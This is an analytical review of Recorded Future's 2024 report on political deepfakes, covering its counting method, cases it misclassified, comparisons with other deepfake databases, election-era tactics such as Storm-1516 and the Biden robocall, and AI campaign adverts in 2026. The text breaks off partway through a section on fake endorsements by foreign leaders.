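# Recorded Future's 2024 report on political deepfakes of public figures

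## What the report counted and how

*Targets, Objectives, and Emerging Tactics of Political Deepfakes*, published by Recorded Future on 24 September 2024, covers 82 deepfakes of public figures from 38 countries. A deepfake is a recording made or altered with artificial intelligence so that a real person seems to say or do something they never said or did. Recorded Future's research team, Insikt Group, gathered the cases, which it dates to between July 2023 and July 2024, and sorted them by the person impersonated and the apparent purpose. It concluded that deepfakes had already had tangible effects on elections.

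Recorded Future is a Boston company that sells threat intelligence, meaning information about hackers, fraudsters and covert influence campaigns, to clients who may become their targets. It counts more than 1,800 businesses and government organisations as clients. Insikt Group is its research division. The advice near the end of the report includes two of the company's own products, one for tracking misuse of a client's logos and the other for finding collections of public figures' faces that a deepfake maker could use. The company's commercial interest in a growing threat is a reason to look closely at how the analysts did their counting, though it does not make their numbers wrong. The analysts disclose little about how they counted.

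### The definition and the method

Insikt Group defines deepfakes as AI audio and video "generated with the intent of altering or impersonating a person's voice, face, or body". This excludes cheapfakes, which are misleading media made without AI by cutting, slowing or relabelling real footage. It also excludes still images, although the analysts describe pornographic deepfakes of several legislators as "videos or images". The definition does not require deception, so a candidate who uses AI to deliver a speech in a language they do not speak has also made a deepfake. The report covers such uses alongside the hostile ones.

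Recorded Future describes its method in a single paragraph. Its analysts assembled the cases and labelled them by hand, in discrete categories, for origin, target and objective. They publish breakdowns by target and objective but not by origin. They do not describe where they searched, in which languages, or with what terms. They also give no threshold for inclusion, so a clip that a few hundred people saw may count as much as one that reached millions. Most of the examples they name link to press articles or fact-checks, which suggests that journalists had found many of the cases first.

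The report also states no standard of proof that AI was involved, and such proof is harder to get than it may seem. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detection software on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media as political fakes or suspected fakes. Given one fake and one genuine item, the best academic and government detectors would have rated the fake as more likely to be fake about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing. On the videos, every commercial tool tested was less accurate than labeling everything fake, although that approach scored well partly because most of the sample was fake. An analyst who wants to know whether AI made a clip usually has to find the original footage or rely on someone who has.

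Insikt Group gives no rate of agreement between analysts labelling the same cases independently, so readers cannot tell how far the labels depend on who applied them. This matters most for objectives, because the analysts had to infer what an often anonymous creator wanted. A closing note ties the report's probability terms, such as "likely" and "almost certainly", to US intelligence community standards, but those standards cover how analysts express judgments and do not describe the sample. Insikt Group also published no list of the 82 cases. It names dozens of examples, including at least one that it acknowledges is from before the window, and readers cannot always tell which are among the 82.

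### Two edited videos and a real candidate

Some of the named examples can be checked, and two of them fail the report's own definition.

On 7 May 2023, a week before Turkey voted, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan played a video at a rally in Istanbul. It seemed to show a founder of the PKK, the outlawed Kurdistan Workers' Party, taking part in a campaign advertisement for Erdoğan's rival, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu. Recorded Future's Insikt Group presents this as a video deepfake. It predates the report's dataset, which starts in July 2023. The analysts note that another Turkish case from May 2023 is too early for the dataset, but they don't say so about this one.

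The video did not need AI either. Ünker and Sparrow (2023), in *Fact check*, traced both halves for the German broadcaster DW. The first came from Kılıçdaroğlu's real advertisement and the second from footage that a Kurdish news agency had published in August 2021. Someone had cut from one to the other, and they concluded that the result did not appear to be a deepfake, although several Turkish outlets had called it one. DFRLab's *A snapshot of Turkey's information environment prior to the presidential election* (2023) reached the same view of the editing. Insikt Group's link leads to an article by the news site Turkish Minute, which does use the word "deepfake", but the Turkish social media post embedded in it describes a montage. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, lists the same article as *Report 3089* under a more careful heading, which refers to "purportedly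 AI-generated" media.

The second case comes from India's 2024 election. A clip appeared to show the home minister, Amit Shah, promising to abolish reservations, India's quotas for historically disadvantaged castes and tribes. Insikt Group lists it as a fake policy announcement. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM traced the clip to an April 2023 speech in which Shah promised to end a quota for Muslims in the state of Telangana. Someone had cut the reference to Muslims and inserted the names of the other groups from a little later in the speech. Chowdhury (2024), in *The Problem With Wrongly Labelling Real Or Edited Videos As 'Deepfakes'*, reported BOOM's conclusion that nobody had used AI to create or alter the clip. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, also classed it as a cheapfake in *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*.

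The word "deepfake" reached the story through a complaint to the Mumbai police by a local official of Shah's party, the BJP. The resulting wire story, which ThePrint ran as *Amit Shah deepfake video*, used the word in its headline. Insikt Group links to a newspaper article on the same police case. So the party with the most to gain from calling the clip an AI fabrication influenced how the press described it. The OECD, an international economic organisation, also took the label from press reports. The explanation attached to its *Jharkhand Congress Account Withheld Over Amit Shah Deepfake Video* (2024) calls the clip a clear example of the use of an AI system.

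Two misfiled cases would barely change the percentages in a set of 82, if they are in the set at all, but they would raise a more serious concern about how analysts checked cases. Fact-checkers had settled the Turkish case sixteen months before the report came out and the Indian one almost five months before. If analysts accepted press labels when corrections were that easy to find, they may have done the same with some of the less famous cases, and nobody outside the company can find out how many without a case list.

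The report also includes Mark Matlock, whose case involved no deepfake. He stood for Reform UK in a London constituency in July 2024, and after the vote a rumour spread online that he did not exist and that AI had generated his picture. He was a real candidate who had missed the count because of pneumonia and had doctored a photograph of himself to add a tie, as BBC's *Reform fake candidates conspiracy theories debunked* recounts. Full Fact also confirmed his identity and cited his explanation that the tie and suit in the leaflet picture had been changed. Insikt Group captions the picture as modified, but uses the episode to illustrate how deepfakes erode public confidence. Because the picture was a retouched still of a real man and impersonated no one, the episode instead illustrates suspicion of deepfakes, which can do damage even when no deepfake is present.

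### Thirty countries out of 38

Of the 38 countries in the dataset ("over 38" in the key findings), 30, or 78.9%, had either held an election between July 2023 and July 2024 or were due to hold one later in 2024. This percentage is easy to misread because the dataset includes only countries where analysts found a deepfake. Calculating the share of voting countries that had deepfakes would require a list of all countries with elections in that period.

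A caption in the report wrongly gives 78.9% as the share of impersonated individuals who were in countries holding an election in 2024. The figure is a share of countries, and some of those may have voted only in 2023. The law firm Steptoe went further in a client briefing, saying that Recorded Future had found deepfakes in "all 30 countries" that held national elections in the period. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that studies elections, counts 74 national elections in 62 countries in 2024 alone, so Insikt Group's cases cover fewer than half of the countries that voted.

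Almost any collection of political clips from these months would have overlapped heavily with the electoral calendar, as the 78.9% does, because so many large and closely watched countries were voting. The 62 countries are about a third of the world's states, but they include India, the United States and Indonesia, and VOA put their combined share of the world's population at more than half. The pool also includes countries that voted in late 2023, and may include all 27 members of the European Union, which elected the European Parliament in June 2024. Insikt Group does not say whether it counted that vote. If it did, all thirteen EU countries in the dataset qualified automatically.

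The overlap also reveals little about the timing or content of the deepfakes. Fraudsters used the likeness of Mugur Isărescu, the governor of Romania's central bank, to promote a scam. Romania is among the 30 because it was due to vote in late 2024, but the scam had nothing to do with an election. To show that elections attract deepfakes, the analysts would need to compare the same countries in months with and without a campaign, but they do not.

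### Two other collections

Other groups were counting deepfakes at the same time and published their rules. The German Marshall Fund (GMF), a research and grant-making organisation, ran an online map of election deepfakes and explained its method in *Spitting Images*. The map starts on 1 September 2023, about a month before an election in Slovakia in which faked audio drew wide attention. GMF includes a case if international media or fact-checkers covered it. If only a small local outlet reported it, staff look for a second source. They count a campaign of related clips as one entry, include still images, flag cases where the use of AI is contested, and delete any item that turns out to be authentic. GMF says the method's main weakness is its reliance on English-language media.

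GMF's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* reports 133 deepfakes in 30 countries. AI-generated audio featured in 69% of the cases, AI-generated video in 55% and images in 20%, with many combining more than one. GMF also calculated that 39% of the elections held since autumn 2023 had featured a significant deepfake campaign, the kind of figure readers have tried to derive from Recorded Future's 30 countries. Comparing GMF's 133 deepfakes with Recorded Future's 82 reveals very little, because a single GMF entry can represent a dozen clips and Insikt Group does not explain how it treated such groups.

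Academics at Purdue University built the other collection, the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database. In *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024) explain that they started with news reports of prominent cases and followed links to further articles and posts, a method called snowball sampling. Their labellers follow a published codebook and record whether the person who shared an item presented it as real, and whether anyone outside the project has verified it. The database includes cheapfakes, a category that would have suited the Erdoğan and Shah videos, and genuine items that were falsely called deepfakes. It is narrower in other ways, covering mainly the United States and at first excluding audio-only items.

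Insikt Group used discrete categories, whereas Walker and colleagues let one item have several communication goals and acknowledge that assigning those goals is partly subjective. Published rules can still leave doubt about what is fake. Lin and colleagues, who drew their test items from this database, used professional annotators, outside experts and external fact-checks, but still could not say whether a genuine newscast about a deepfake should count as true or false.

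The mix of deepfakes in a collection depends heavily on the rules for including them. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) classifies 70 items from the 2024 US presidential election. Only 11.6% were both realistic and hostile to the person shown, while more than three quarters were openly unrealistic, such as a candidate as a superhero or a film villain. In Insikt Group's collection, the two largest groups are scams and fabricated statements. The two collections differ in country and medium as well as in how people chose the items, so neither represents political deepfakes in general.

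### Why the cases cannot show prevalence or a trend

All three collections include only deepfakes that somebody noticed. They miss any that circulate in a private chat, fool their audience and never reach a fact-checker. GMF found that many of its own entries had first spread through WhatsApp groups, so the number missed could be large. It also logged 36 deepfakes related to the 2024 US elections and only four related to that year's British election. Britain may have had fewer, or its six-week campaign may have given reporters less time to find them.

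A wider count by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a body of researchers, has the same limitation. The panel recorded some use of generative AI in 80% of countries with competitive elections, according to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*. The countries where it recorded none were mainly small, and may have had less AI content or fewer people looking for it.

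Measuring how common deepfakes are requires a larger body of material to count them against. In *2024 Elections Report*, Jacob (2024) examined the 258 election-related fact-checks that BOOM, a site covering India, produced between March and May 2024. AI-generated material appeared in 12 of them, or just under 5%. Nine were voice clones and three were deepfake videos. This is a share of what one newsroom chose to check, and it doesn't measure how many people saw each item. It does allow a comparison with older kinds of falsehood, which a set made up only of deepfakes does not.

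Recorded Future says in its web summary of the report that deepfakes for financial gain, election manipulation, character assassination and pornography are "on the rise". But the dataset covers one twelve-month window, and the company gives no comparable earlier count for those categories, which it would need to show an increase. The Purdue database goes back to 2017, and most of its verified fakes date from 2023 and 2024. But its compilers only began collecting in June 2023, so they counted earlier years differently, relying on whatever people still remembered or could still find.

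## Whom the deepfakes impersonated and for what purpose

Insikt Group sorted the public figures impersonated in the deepfakes into four groups. Current and former heads of state or government formed the largest, with cases from 23 countries. Elected and other officials, including ministers, legislators, mayors and the heads of two central banks, made up 20 of the 82 cases (24.4%). Electoral candidates came next, followed by journalists and news presenters.

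One person can belong to several of these groups. Claudia Sheinbaum appears as mayor of Mexico City in the passage on officials and as president-elect in the passage on scams. She campaigned for the presidency in between. Rishi Sunak was both prime minister and a candidate when Britain voted in July 2024. One deepfake can also imitate two people with different roles, as the faked Slovak audio of September 2023 did with a party leader and a journalist. Insikt Group does not explain which role it counted in these cases.

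The analysts conclude that the most visible public figures are the most common targets, but their method made that result almost inevitable. They set out to collect deepfakes of "highly visible public figures" and relied on press coverage, and the press is more likely to cover a faked president than a faked councillor. One of the few local cases is a deepfake that showed the mayor of Costa Rica, a municipality in the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso do Sul, insulting constituents. Even that case had reached a court, and Insikt Group links to a legal news site's story about a fine for a would-be mayoral candidate.

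Some deepfakes of journalists attacked the press, while others used a journalist's authority to sell something. In faked audio from February 2024, the German newsreader Susanne Daubner appeared to apologise for her programme's "manipulation" of the news. Fraudsters used deepfakes of the French presenter Elise Lucet and the footballer Kylian Mbappé to promote a gambling scam. Recorded Future also cites the Coalition for Women in Journalism, a press freedom group, which detected as many deepfakes of journalists in the first three months of 2024 as in all of 2023.

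### The case of Bassirou Diomaye Faye

After Bassirou Diomaye Faye won Senegal's presidential election on 24 March 2024, a video spread online that supposedly showed him disparaging France in English. The video actually showed Ousmane Sonko, the leader of Faye's party, whom Faye soon appointed prime minister. Someone had added AI-generated English audio to footage of a speech Sonko gave in French in 2021.

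Insikt Group thinks the people behind the video were likely exploiting the short period in which a new president is powerful but not yet well known abroad. It cites research in which 72.7% of survey respondents correctly identified a deepfake of a familiar person, but only 43.9% did so when the person was unfamiliar. The analysts also take the use of English as a sign that the video was deliberately aimed at foreigners who would not recognise Faye.

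The dates don't fit this account very well. Nigerian fact-checkers found that the video had been on YouTube since September 2023, six months before the election. Whoever made it had therefore chosen English and attributed false words to Sonko long before Faye was president-elect. After the election, the clip's audience grew and, it seems, the name attached to it changed. The people who passed it off as Faye may have been exploiting his obscurity, or they may have confused two allied politicians. Either way, the deepfake impersonated Sonko, and a false label presented him as Faye. Relabelling is a cheapfake technique that works just as well on footage that is already fake.

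### Five objectives

Insikt Group also assigned objectives to the cases. The case numbers below are its published shares multiplied by 82, not its own figures.

| Objective | Published share | Cases (calculated) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial gain | 26.8% | 22 | Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, endorses a cryptocurrency scheme |
| False statements | 25.6% | 21 | A Pakistani candidate, Muhammad Basharat Raja, announces his withdrawal |
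| Electioneering | 15.8% | 13 | The late Indonesian leader Suharto encourages people to vote |
| Character assassination | 10.9% | 9 | The Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., takes drugs |
| Non-consensual pornography | 10.9% | 9 | Sexual deepfakes of the US representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez |

The text gives an objective for 74 of the 82 deepfakes. Scams are the most common objective, with one more case than false statements. Reclassifying one scam as a false statement would reverse that order, and the eight cases without a stated objective could also change it. Another collection, of 78 deepfakes, contains only four scams.

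### Where the labels overlap

The five labels classify deepfakes by different criteria. "Financial gain" describes a motive, and "false statements" describes what the recording contains. "Electioneering" depends largely on who uses the recording and when, while "character assassination" refers to the intended harm. Pornography is a type of content, to which Insikt Group adds a presumed purpose, "to intimidate and cause reputational harm". A single deepfake can fit three or four of these labels, although the published categories are separate.

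The report classifies the fake robocall in which President Joe Biden's voice told Democrats to skip a primary election as electioneering, although it was also a false statement. It lists the fake video of Raja withdrawing from Pakistan's 2024 election under false statements, but a voter who believed it would have had no reason to vote for him. Both recordings could have had much the same effect on voters.

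Electioneering also covers both friendly and hostile uses. The party of Imran Khan, Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, used an AI version of him to address a rally he could not attend. In Argentina, the campaign of presidential candidate Sergio Massa made a video of his rival Javier Milei discussing a market in human organs, to make people fear Milei. The combined figure of 15.8% doesn't show how many of the 13 cases were attacks.

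Some of the character assassination cases were jokes. Insikt Group's examples include clips of Volodymyr Zelensky and Emmanuel Macron dancing, which it says appealed to users' humour. Another is the AI double of Vladimir Putin that asked the real Putin, in a live broadcast, about his rumoured body doubles, though it is unclear whose character this was meant to attack.

In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) separate such cases more clearly. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around those countries' 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, journalists and officials, and, in India, consultants and influencers who make political content. They then sorted AI portrayals of candidates by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal is promotional or derogatory.

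Daepp and colleagues distinguish four types. A "soft fake" is flattering and obviously AI-generated, such as a cartoonish image of India's prime minister with religious iconography. An "auth fake" is a serious portrayal that the candidate has authorised and in which the use of AI is not apparent, such as a speech dubbed into another language. A "deep roast" openly mocks its target. They reserve "deepfake" for derogatory portrayals that hide their use of AI, which were a small subset of what their interviewees had seen. Their evidence is qualitative, with one researcher coding all the interviews, so it can't be used to calculate percentages to compare with Insikt Group's.

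The scheme would split the electioneering cases sensibly. Khan's speech would be an auth fake, and Suharto's return would be a soft fake, assuming viewers knew he was dead. The dancing presidents would be deep roasts if viewers could tell that the clips were jokes. But the scheme has no good place for scams. A deepfake of Sheinbaum recommending an investment hides that it is fake and portrays her somewhat favourably, so it would count as an auth fake even though she authorised nothing. The Biden robocall is similarly hard to classify because it relied on his standing with Democrats instead of attacking it. In both cases the main victim is the person deceived, which a scheme based on how a recording portrays the politician doesn't account for.

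### Did the scams exploit elections?

Fourteen of the 22 scam cases promoted investments, making investment scams the most common sub-category in the dataset. A Canadian man reportedly lost more than $11,000 after a deepfake of Trudeau led him to a cryptocurrency exchange.

Recorded Future also claims that these deepfakes "likely capitalized on heightened media attention during electoral periods". In the US intelligence standards it follows, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. The analysts counted scams that used public figures, but the link to elections is a guess about why the fraudsters chose those faces at that time. Readers could easily mistake this guess for a measurement because it is in the same sentence as the 26.8% figure.

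Some of the named cases coincided with elections. Fraudsters impersonated Sheinbaum and Sunak in the year that Mexico and Britain voted, and a scam video of the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, spread shortly before a presidential election. But Insikt Group's examples also include Trudeau, Canada's finance minister Chrystia Freeland and Australia's finance minister Katy Gallagher, and neither Canada nor Australia held a national election between July 2023 and the end of 2024. Two more are central bankers, who don't stand for office.

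A simpler explanation for all of these cases is that investment fraudsters need a face that people recognise and associate with money or authority. Finance ministers and central bankers have such faces whether or not there is an election. That would also explain why the gambling scam used Mbappé. Elections may still help fraudsters by putting more politicians in the news and making a new video of one less surprising.

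Interviewees in both Taiwan and India also told Daepp and colleagues that AI was increasingly used in scams and fraud, but as a concern beyond political communication. Most of the 22 cases seem better classified that way. They show that politicians' faces are useful to criminals, and a reader interested in attempts to sway voters could reasonably exclude them. That would leave 60 cases, 35% of them false statements.

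### Women as targets

Women made up 37.8% of the targets (31 of 82) and 62.5% of the journalists. Insikt Group found 20 officials and fewer journalists, so the 62.5% must be either five of eight journalists or ten of sixteen. Both numbers are too small to support a general claim about women in journalism.

All nine pornographic deepfakes that the analysts found in the twelve months they covered showed women in politics, and none showed a journalist. The one male example they mention, an alleged sex tape of the Turkish candidate Muharrem İnce, is from before that period. Women would account for 22 of the 73 non-pornographic cases, or 30%, if each case had one target. Whether 30% is high depends on what share of equally prominent politicians and journalists are women, which Insikt Group does not report.

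The count of nine cases is also uncertain. The politicians named are Ocasio-Cortez, the Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni, the Dutch legislator Caroline van der Plas and four British women: Angela Rayner, Penny Mordaunt, Priti Patel and Stella Creasy. The links for the four British politicians lead to one Guardian article and one Channel 4 News investigation. These could account for several of the nine cases or only a couple, depending on whether the analysts counted victims, videos or websites. Such investigations can also miss many victims, because women may not know that the material exists and may not want to publicise it if they do.

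Insikt Group's label is based on the assumption that the makers wanted to intimidate these women or ruin their reputations. Some may have, but Daepp and colleagues mention a YouTuber, arrested in 2021, who sold pornographic deepfakes of politicians and other public figures in Taiwan. His motive would be classed as financial gain. The women are harmed whichever label is right, even if nobody believes the images are real. Recorded Future warns that such material could deter women from running for office. This is plausible, but researchers cannot test it with a collection of clips. They would have to ask women who considered running and decided against it.

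### Open campaign use in 2026

The electioneering category has changed most since the report came out, at least in the United States. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university-based group that tracks American political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated adverts in the 2024 campaigns. For the 2026 midterm elections, it had counted 220 adverts and more than $137 million in spending by 11 October, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a later total of $187 million. It does not say who counted, but it puts the increase since 2024 at more than 3,000-fold, which is consistent with Wesleyan's 2024 figure.

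The Wesleyan Media Project explains its method in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Staff look for adverts with an AI disclaimer, follow reports from news media and the advertising tracker AdImpact, and check adverts their own coders flag as likely to contain AI. By early September they had identified at least 164 adverts, with spending of just under $80 million by AdImpact's estimates, up from 33 adverts and about $20 million in May. They call this an undercount because many uses of AI leave no visible trace and no federal rule requires disclosure.

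Part of the rise since 2024 may come from more thorough searching, because the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (May 2026) introduced the AI count. But missed spending in 2024 could not plausibly explain the whole gap between $50,000 and $137 million.

The sum is still small compared with the rest of the campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) puts advertising for the two parties' Senate candidates at $463 million in just the two weeks to 11 October. Some AI adverts are also not deepfakes. Wesleyan includes adverts in which AI merely replaced stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. One advert against New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, featured a Tooth Fairy who could no longer afford to pay children for their teeth.

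Many of the others impersonate a rival. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes an advert from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, in which an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, defaces a Bible with a crayon and says that God was non-binary. In Pennsylvania, the Republican candidate for governor released an advert in which a fake Josh Shapiro, the sitting Democratic governor, says that AI made the advert and then boasts of having fast-tracked data centres. Outside groups do the same. PolitiFact counted six AI adverts mocking Talarico that the group Citizens for Sanity posted over several days.

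Insikt Group could classify all of these adverts as electioneering, because campaigns or their allies made them, but the Paxton advert is also a fabricated statement and an attempt at character assassination. Classifying the adverts by Daepp and colleagues' question, whether the AI is obvious, is not easy either. More than 70% of the adverts in Wesleyan's October count carried no disclaimer, but the AI in some may still be obvious, since a viewer may recognise an absurd scene as fake without being told. In Michigan, an advert showing the Democratic candidate Abdul El-Sayed in an invented family photograph carried both a written and a spoken disclosure, but disclosing that AI helped make an advert does not tell viewers which parts of it are false.

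Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the adverts in the October count and 88% of the spending. Travis Ridout, one of Wesleyan's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or favourably to AI adverts because their party's leaders support the technology. By Solender's count, only four states prohibit some uses of deepfakes in political adverts, and 27 more require some form of disclosure. Georgia does not require disclosure, and a Republican group there ran undisclosed deepfakes of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments.

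American campaigns have been bolder than the Indian creators Daepp and colleagues interviewed, who often kept their AI content obvious or flattering because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. But an advert need not fool anyone, as a consultant in India had already explained. His team made an image of a candidate deliberately cartoonish, and he said people who understood its message did not care whether it was real.

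## The five tactics the report called new, and its advice

Recorded Future sorts the deepfakes by target and objective. It also describes five tactics that it considers emerging, which differ mainly in whose credibility the maker exploits: invented whistleblowers, audio presented as a leak or a phone call, copied news branding, fake endorsements by foreign leaders, and fake relatives of politicians.

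Insikt Group associates these tactics especially with well-resourced actors from Russia and China, but its examples only partly support this. A Russian operation made the whistleblower videos. But an American consultant arranged the best-known phone call, the fake endorsement by China's president began as a parody, and the analysts don't identify who was behind the fake French relatives. Apart from two cases involving relatives, they don't say how many of the 82 deepfakes used each tactic.

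### Invented whistleblowers

In July 2024 a story spread that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had bought a Bugatti for $4.5 million on a trip to France. Viewers saw an invoice for the car and someone posing as a Bugatti employee. Bugatti confirmed that the invoice was forged, according to Facta's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* (2025).

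The story relied on the apparent authority of an insider, since someone who works for a carmaker might know who had bought a car. Viewers had no real footage of this stranger to compare with the video. The invoice looked like independent confirmation, although it came from the same people.

Researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina first identified Storm-1516, the Russian influence operation behind the story, in December 2023, and Microsoft later named it. VIGINUM (2025), the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, analysed 77 Storm-1516 operations up to March 2025. It estimated that in more than half of them, the operators had recruited people to record voiceovers, pose as whistleblowers or take part in staged scenes. In one video from October 2023, a woman said that she worked for Cartier in New York and that Zelenska had spent more than $1 million there. Facta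 reports that the woman was real, lived in Russia and had never worked for Cartier.

A video like that is not a deepfake by Recorded Future's own definition, because nobody has used AI to alter or imitate a person, and it does not impersonate a public figure. Insikt Group describes the people in its whistleblower examples as suspected paid actors, yet it captions two of the videos as deepfakes. It also does not establish whether the Bugatti employee was an actor or an AI creation. If any of the 82 cases are unaltered footage of actors, no rule on labelling AI content would cover them.

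Some Storm-1516 whistleblowers fit the definition. Before Germany's 2025 election, the operation used AI to recreate a former adviser to Marcus Faber, who chaired the German parliament's defence committee. In the video, the fake adviser claimed that Faber was a Russian agent. The adviser was a real person, but not the kind of highly visible figure the dataset was meant to cover.

Once the video is made, operators post it from a throwaway account, pay an influencer to post it, or plant the story on one of more than 290 fake news sites run by John Mark Dougan, an American former police officer living in Russia. Pro-Russian accounts then share it. One account holder admitted to being paid $100 to post a false video about Haitians voting illegally in the United States. JD Vance, then a senator, repeated an earlier story about Zelensky buying two yachts. People who hear a claim from a politician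 may never see the video it came from, so the quality of the fake matters less at that stage.

### Copied news branding

In February 2024 a fake France24 bulletin reported an attempt to assassinate the French president, Emmanuel Macron. It combined a deepfake of a presenter with the channel's graphics. Other deepfakers did the same with the BBC. These fakes rely on trust in the broadcaster, because viewers may not recognise the presenter but take the logo as a sign that journalists have checked the story.

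Storm-1516 has continued to copy news brands. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes four false stories that accounts linked to the operation spread between 30 July and 17 August 2026, using cloned websites and logos of reputable outlets. Earlier that year, the operation published a fake BBC report linking Zelensky to a stolen Cézanne, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). The title of NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* gives an 850% rise in Russian use of the tactic over one year, although the starting number may have been very small.

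Copying a web page or logo doesn't require AI, so a cloned site with a made-up article is closer to a cheapfake than a deepfake. Wider use of this tactic therefore doesn't necessarily mean there are more deepfakes.

Investigators now know more about who pays for the operation. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) recounts that the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Russian think tank, for directing and subsidising deepfakes about candidates in the 2024 US election. In November 2026 hackers published data from Dougan's devices. Hock's *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (2026) reports that the data confirms the think tank financed him. In 2022 and 2023 he also regularly received proof of payment for his fake websites from a man whom earlier media reports place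 in a sabotage unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Most of those payments would predate the first known Storm-1516 stories, so they are better evidence of who funded the websites than of who funded the videos.

The operation also remained active in elections. Hock reports attempts to stir up voters before the 2026 state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. In *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), the small outlet YAC News reports on faked claims about three Democrats before the US midterms.

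### Audio posing as a leak

One fake recording seemed to catch Keir Starmer, later Britain's prime minister, calling supporters of his own Labour Party "thick". A supposed leak imitates the politician's voice and explains why the words are so unlike his public remarks. Listeners expect politicians to be franker in private, and they don't expect a secret recording to have video or good sound.

Audio made up 17% of Recorded Future's cases (14 of 82), but 40% of the deepfakes used to fabricate statements, which would be eight or nine of 21. More than half of the audio cases were therefore fabricated statements. Audio alone is enough to fake a remark, but not a pornographic clip or a video of a president dancing.

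The German Marshall Fund's figure for AI audio, 69%, includes videos with cloned voices, while Recorded Future's 17% appears to cover only audio-only recordings. A video of Justin Trudeau recommending a cryptocurrency in a cloned voice would count toward the first figure but not the second, so the gap does not mean that the two groups found different kinds of deepfake.

### The Biden robocall

Insikt Group's main example of the audio tactic was a set of phone calls, not a leak. On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people heard what sounded like President Joe Biden on the phone. The voice used one of his favourite words, "malarkey", and urged them to save their vote for November, although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election.

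The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, explained in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) what had happened. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script. For $150, a street magician he knew turned it into speech with commercial voice-cloning software. Kramer then sent the recording and a list of likely Democratic voters to a calling company, which placed 9,581 calls. The whole job took 36 hours, according to the League of Women Voters, a civic group that later sued him.

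Kramer also exploited trust in a second person. Biden's name was not on the ballot, and local Democrats were asking people to write it in. Kramer told investigators that he deliberately had the calls display the phone number of a former state party chair who was helping to run that campaign.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for falsifying the caller ID, so he could have been fined even if a human impressionist had voiced the calls. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, had agreed in August to pay $1 million.

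New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer on 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 charges of impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls but said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. His defence argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, that the recording did not include Biden's name, and that Biden was not a declared candidate there. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer on every count, as Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

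The League and three voters had more success in civil court. In October 2025 the magistrate judge wrote that the acquittal did not block their claims, which rested on different laws and a lower standard of proof (US District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Report and Recommendation*, 2025). Kramer never appeared, so the court accepted the plaintiffs' factual allegations without a trial. On 21 November the court ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from making similar calls anywhere in the country. He said he would not pay the $22,500 total or the FCC's fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

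All three voters had realised the call was not from Biden and had voted. Their case established that Kramer was liable for trying to keep people from the polls, but not that he kept anyone away.

### Fake voices after 2024

Recorded Future predicted that hostile actors would almost certainly consider using deepfake audio in phone calls to interfere in elections. Later counts do not test this well. SC Media's *Deepfake incidents targeting US officials rise* reports that the news site Cybernews found 156 deepfake incidents involving serving US officials over two years. Of these, 90 imitated Donald Trump and 13 imitated his secretary of state, Marco Rubio. The cases came from an incident database kept by the company Resemble.ai, according to TechRadar's *New report claims Trump is the most deepfaked US politicans*. The total covers deepfakes in general, so it does not measure how often someone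 cloned an official's voice for a phone call.

American rules on AI calls have not loosened so far. In February 2024 the FCC confirmed that existing limits on artificial voices in phone calls cover cloned voices. In August 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth asked it to let political callers use AI voices in calls to mobile phones without prior consent. The National Consumer Law Center opposed this in Rouzer's *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (2026), warning of deepfakes that mimic recognisable voices. An FCC spokesperson told Reuters that the agency had "zero plans" to act on the petition, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026). The petition concerns consent, which is separate from the law on false caller ID that Kramer broke.

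### Foreign leaders and invented relatives

In December 2023, a month before Taiwan's presidential election, TikTok users there saw a deepfake of China's president, Xi Jinping, encouraging them to vote. Its creator meant to make fun of Xi, but other users reposted it with captions supporting either the Kuomintang or the Taiwan People's Party, rival parties in the election.

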